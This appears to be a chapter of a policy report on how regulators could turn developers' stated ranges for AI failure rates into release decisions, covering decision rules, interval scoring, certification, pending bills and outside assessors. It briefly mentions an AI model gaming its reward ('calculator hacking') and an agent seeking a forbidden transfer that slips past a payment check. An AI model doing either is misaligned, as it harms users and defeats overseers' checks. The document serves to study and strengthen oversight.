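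## How regulators could use stated ranges

Monitoring and incident reports help a regulator only once a model is in use. To act before release, the regulator needs a rule that turns the developer's stated range into a decision.

### Four decision rules

A regulator could approve a model only if the upper bound of its stated range is below a limit. It could also cap the size of the release according to the upper bound, ask for more evidence whenever the range includes the limit, or impose stricter duties when the range is wider. The table applies each rule to the 100,000 clean test conversations, with a limit of 10 failures in 100,000.

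| Rule | Range covers sampling error only (0 to 3 in 100,000) | Range also covers 1% untested use (0 to 1,003 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if the upper bound is below the limit | Approve | Refuse |
| Allow at most 100 expected failures | 3.3 million conversations | About 10,000 conversations |
| Ask for more evidence if the range includes the limit | Approve | Ask for more |
| Require full monitoring if the range is wider than 100 in 100,000 | Ordinary duties | Full monitoring |

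The test record is the same in both columns, so a regulator first has to decide whether a stated range must include the unidentified part. If the rule doesn't specify this, developers will have a strong incentive to leave it out.

Under the approval rule, a developer could see up to four failures in 100,000 tests and still pass, because the upper bound after four failures is 9.2 in 100,000. A model exactly at the limit would pass about 3% of the time. The rule would also reject some acceptable models. A model with a true failure rate of three in 100,000 conversations would be rejected 18% of the time. The share of approved models that are over the limit could be higher than 3%, because it depends on which models apply. If nine in ten applicants were just above the limit and the tenth failed once in 100,000 conversations, about a fifth of the approved models would be over the limit.

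A cap on the size of the release suits harms that add up, and it works well with staged releases. But a developer could sell one model as ten products, each with its own allowance of 100 failures, and 20 developers could together cause 2,000 failures while each stayed within its allowance. The allowance therefore has to cover everything built on a model, and the regulator has to decide how much harm it will accept from the whole industry. The cap is useless for catastrophes, because if the regulator would accept an expected 0.001 catastrophes, 100,000 clean tests would justify a release of only 33 conversations.

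The third rule lets the regulator avoid a decision on weak evidence. With the same limit, four failures or fewer would mean approval, 16 or more would mean refusal, and anything in between would mean more testing. A model exactly at the limit would need more testing 92% of the time. It might remain undecided for a long time, since measuring such a rate to within 10% takes about 3.8 million tests. As with any extended test, the developer has to fix the plan for further tests before the first test.

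When a range is wide because some kinds of use haven't been tested, only tests of those kinds will narrow it, and 1,000 of them without a failure would bring the upper bound down to about 7 in 100,000, low enough for approval. The regulator should therefore ask for evidence on whatever adds most to the range's width. It also has to decide whether the model can be sold in the meantime, because a developer that can already sell its model gains from leaving the question open.

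Imposing extra duties when a developer's stated range is wide, such as full monitoring or a smaller first release, gives the developer a reason to learn more about the model's failure rate. On its own, though, this rule would treat a model known to fail 5% of the time more leniently than one that fails somewhere between 0% and 1% of the time, so regulators also need to limit the failure rate itself.

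### Making honest ranges pay

All four rules give developers an incentive to state a range that is too narrow. A regulator can counter this by having developers register their ranges before release and scoring those ranges afterwards. OpenAI has already registered single-number forecasts for GPT-5.4 in this way. The registration has to fix the list of misbehaviours, the grader and its instructions, the traffic that the grader will sample, and the dates. Otherwise the developer could later change one of these to bring the result inside the range.

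Statisticians have a standard scoring rule for this, the interval score. For a range from l to u, with a permitted error rate of α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the actual value, if it falls outside).

Lower scores are better. For a 95% range, α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 40. If a developer raises the upper end, u, slightly, the width always grows by that amount, but the penalty shrinks by 40 times that amount whenever the actual value is above u. These effects balance on average when the actual value is above u 2.5% of the time. The same holds at the lower end, so a developer gets its best average score by stating a range that it expects the actual value to fall outside 5% of the time.

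Misbehaviour rates can differ by a factor of several hundred, so it makes sense to calculate the score on their base-ten logarithms. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking in 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. If the company had registered a range from half to twice its forecast, the width would have been log 4, or 0.6. The actual rate was about one order of magnitude above the top of that range, so the penalty would have been about 40.6 and the score 41.2. A range from 1/21 of the forecast to 21 times the forecast would have included the actual rate and scored 2.6.

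The next table applies the score to all 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4.

| Range around each forecast | Width | Misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 either way | 0.60 | 5 | about 4 |
| Factor of 5 either way | 1.40 | 1 | 2.63 |
| Factor of 21 either way | 2.64 | 0 | 2.64 |
| Factor of 100 either way | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

The score penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution, but it can't distinguish a factor of 5 from a factor of 21, because the comparison depends on one bad forecast. A regulator would need results from several releases to tell a well-calibrated developer from a lucky one. The regulator would also have to set a floor for very low rates, since zero has no logarithm. With a floor of one in a billion, a range from zero to 3 in 100,000 is about 4.5 orders of magnitude wide.

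A good score also has to be worth more to a developer than a quick approval. Suppose understating the upper bound gets a model approved a month earlier, which is worth $50 million to the developer, and there is a 30% chance that the regulator later finds the actual rate outside the range. The fine would have to exceed about $167 million for understatement to lose the developer money on average. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would cap penalties for breaking its reporting rules at $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A regulator could also reward accuracy by allowing developers a larger first release if their past ranges contained the actual rates, and widening their new ranges if not.

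Scoring doesn't work for events too rare to observe. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and one company puts the chance at 1% while another puts it at one in a million. About nine times out of ten, a decade passes without a catastrophe, and any sensible score then favours the second company. The first company would score better on average over many centuries. If a catastrophe does happen, the damage may exceed what the company could pay. A developer's record on common failures is some evidence of its honesty, but it doesn't show that the developer can estimate a risk nobody has seen.

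### Certifying a fixed failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, work out the approval rule in detail. In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input variations that the certificate covers, such as glare on a camera lens or changes in phrasing. In the second stage, a statistical tool calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than δ.

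The proposal compares δ to a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. Engineering can't settle that trade-off, so the authority would set δ publicly before any testing. This is the most useful part of the proposal because it stops a developer from choosing a limit to suit its results and lets others repeat the test when the system changes.

The tool, RoMA, is harder to defend. It takes one input, makes many small random changes to it, and for each change records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be transformed so that they do, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would cross the failure threshold. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

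The bell curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates far lower than its samples could show directly. If the failure threshold is six standard deviations above the average score, the curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion, even from 1,000 samples. Suppose, though, that one change in 10,000 puts the network into a different state where it always fails. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 samples includes such a change. The sampled scores would then still follow a bell curve and pass the check for one, but the estimate would be 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing a narrow region of failures could lead to a false certificate.

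They cite experiments in which RoMA came very close to the exact answer. In one, it estimated that a language model would withstand 94.44% of random typing errors in one case and 93.94% in another. The true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. This is good accuracy for failure rates of around 6%, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. The second estimate also slightly understated the risk, which an upper bound must not do.

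With language models, the scores often fail the check for a bell curve when the changes are typing errors. One remedy in the paper is to choose a related set of changes for which the check succeeds, such as replacing words with synonyms. The certificate would then cover rewording but not typing errors, which real users often make. Levy and Perl would have the developer flag what the certificate leaves out, but those inputs would still widen the range for real use.

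gRoMA's margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of results between 0 and 1 but is very cautious about rare failures. For 100,000 clean tests it gives an upper bound of 387 in 100,000, about 130 times as high as the rule of three. To certify a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 billion billion inputs. At a billion inputs per second, that would take 73 years.

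The paper illustrates the method with an automatic emergency braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but it reports no test results for a real system. It compares the hourly limit directly with a failure probability per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if each misread image counted as a failure, the limit per image would have to be about one in 100 trillion. The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so a network that misses one pedestrian in 100 under perfect conditions could still pass.

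RoMA treats failures as random accidents and leaves out deliberate attacks. That is reasonable for scratches on a lens, but a certified chatbot failure rate of one in a billion random variations would be little help in predicting whether someone who searches for a variation that works will find one. For accidental chatbot failures, a regulator could adopt the first stage of the proposal and use plain sampling for the second. The resulting bounds would be much higher than one in a billion, but they would not depend on a bell curve.

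### Why aviation can use one in a billion

The limit in the braking example comes from aviation. Levy and Perl explain that a guideline called ARP 4754 ranks each function of an aircraft by how serious its failure would be, and allows a critical function such as flight control at most one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli showed that no realistic amount of testing could confirm a rate that low.

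Aircraft makers meet the one-in-a-billion figure through design. If a piece of hardware fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent copies fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. Engineers can test one copy long enough to measure its failure rate, then examine the design for anything that could disable both copies at once. For software, the regulator looks at how the company built it. The standard DO-178 requires developers of the most critical software to trace every requirement through to the code and the tests. The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore mainly a target used to decide how much redundancy and scrutiny each part needs.

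This approach has an excellent record. Levy and Perl cite a 2011 paper that found that no commercial aircraft had crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. But design evidence also has limits. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software followed a flawed specification by repeatedly pushing the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

AI developers can't offer the same kind of evidence about a model, because nobody can trace a requirement through to its weights. Exact mathematical verification works only for small networks, up to a few thousand artificial neurons. But developers can offer design evidence about the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a bank's AI agent has a clean test record, which supports the claim that it attempts a forbidden transfer in at most 3 of 100,000 tasks. If engineers can show that a separate payment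 check lets through at most one forbidden transfer in 10,000, whatever the agent tries, the bank can claim a rate of at most 3 in a billion tasks. This claim depends mainly on the check being that reliable whatever the agent tries, since an agent might find the one kind of transfer that the check misses.

### What laws and bills ask developers to state

No major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for AI systems, according to Levy and Perl. The closest thing to a request for a range is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of serious risks, but they are allowed to use words instead of numbers. They also define risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for uncertainties such as incomplete elicitation.

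California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Neither law requires a failure rate, a range or a confidence level. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 because California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce it. Registered ranges would at least give the state claims to check against later results.

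According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both states count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage come from a single incident. The federal draft it compares them with omits this condition. If 30,000 bad answers each harmed one person, the combined harm would not count as catastrophic under either state's definition. The state laws therefore focus on the events that testing is least able to bound, and leave out the frequent, smaller harms for which a range would be most informative.

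*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. Either of these two bills could include a limit on the upper bound of a stated risk range. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

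An earlier text of that bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from July, would let developers choose their own risk thresholds. It would define risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Read as a simple expected-value test, this would allow a model with $10 billion of benefits a year and a 10% annual chance of a $50 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $5 billion. If the evidence could only narrow that chance to between 10% and 30%, the expected loss would be $5 billion to $15 billion. The model would pass at the bottom of the range and fail at the top. The definition doesn't specify which end to use, but a regulator could fix this in one line by requiring the upper bound.

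The July text also gives the private organisations that verify developers' safety work an incentive to be vague. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified had inadequate protection, but could keep it by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier can therefore protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness, much as a forecaster can avoid misses by stating very wide ranges. The interval score would penalise a verifier for stating ranges that wide.

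The SAFE AI Act would go further than limits on individual models. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". That growth would be difficult to measure. METR's 50% time horizon rose by about half between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but the two 95% intervals mostly overlap. Comparing the models task by task would measure the difference more precisely than comparing the intervals, though it would not remove doubts about what the tasks measure. The bill would also allow limits on the inputs to development, such as computing power, which are easier to measure.

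The same bill would give the government emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the government would rely mostly on signs of danger that had already appeared.

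### Safety cases and outside assessors

Some of this could happen without a new law. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. A range would fit naturally in a safety case, because a safety case has to list the assumptions behind its conclusion. Confidence falls as an argument gets longer, just as it does when uncertain factors are multiplied. If a conclusion depends on five claims, 95% confidence in each guarantees only 75% confidence in the conclusion.

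Outsiders can check such an argument only if they can see the evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

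Assessors inside a company can find out what isn't in the published results, such as whether the developer extended a failed test, dropped an awkward category, or ran five versions of a test and reported the best one. They can do this without repeating every test. If an assessor checks 50 randomly chosen test records against the original logs and finds no discrepancies, they can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of all the records are wrong.

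But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the main point in its title. An assessor with full access can correct a careless or misleading range, but cannot bound a failure rate in conditions that nobody tested. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Access helps most when the assessor has a specific claim to check, such as a registered range.

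### Objections to numerical limits

A common objection is that a figure such as 3 in 100,000 gives false precision, because it looks exact and readers may remember it long after they have forgotten the assumptions. This happened with the one-in-a-billion limit for the braking system. Using words instead is no safer, since in the outbreak forecasts, someone who put the risk at 0.005% and someone who put it at 1% could both have called it "low". A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring two upper bounds side by side, one for sampling error alone and one that includes untested conditions. Readers are less likely to put too much trust in 3 in 100,000 if they see 1,003 in 100,000 next to it.

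A developer may also choose the harms, the test conversations and the grader. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) notes that under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire a licensed verifier of its choice, which would report every six months. These choices can make a result misleading even if the verifiers are honest. If five verifiers each calculate a 95% upper bound from separate tests and the developer publishes only the lowest, the chance that the published bound is too low can be as high as 23%. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). A regulator could also assign verifiers at random, require developers to register every test before running it, and fix the list of harms, though somebody would still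 have to decide which harms go on it.

Testing can cause longer delays than one would expect from the number of tests. A developer can run another 200,000 short conversations quickly, but it takes far longer to build a reliable grader, recruit people for an uplift trial or review the results. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial with novices. A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay, but the evaluation might then be unfinished when the model is released. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the government must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluation isn't finished in time. The requirement is then effective only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. A better compromise would be to allow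 a small release at the deadline, with its size set by the upper bound on risk so far. The developer could then start earning revenue while testing continued, and a backlog at the agency wouldn't lead to full approval. Even a small release would be unsuitable for a model that might cause a catastrophe on its first day.

The last objection is that regulators shouldn't use numbers at all to decide whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable. Testing can't establish the rates that matter, experts' estimates differ by factors of hundreds, and people who never agreed to a risk may reject it however small the expected harm. Defenders of numerical limits reply that every release accepts some level of risk, and that an unstated limit is harder to challenge than a published one.

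A regulator could address both sides' concerns by treating an upper bound above the limit as enough to refuse a release, but not treating one below it as enough to approve a release. For approval, the developer would also have to show why the catastrophe could not happen, for example because the model has no access to the systems it would need. This rule would keep some safe models off the market, but it would also prevent a developer from getting permission to risk thousands of lives on the basis of 100,000 test conversations without a failure and a convenient assumption.
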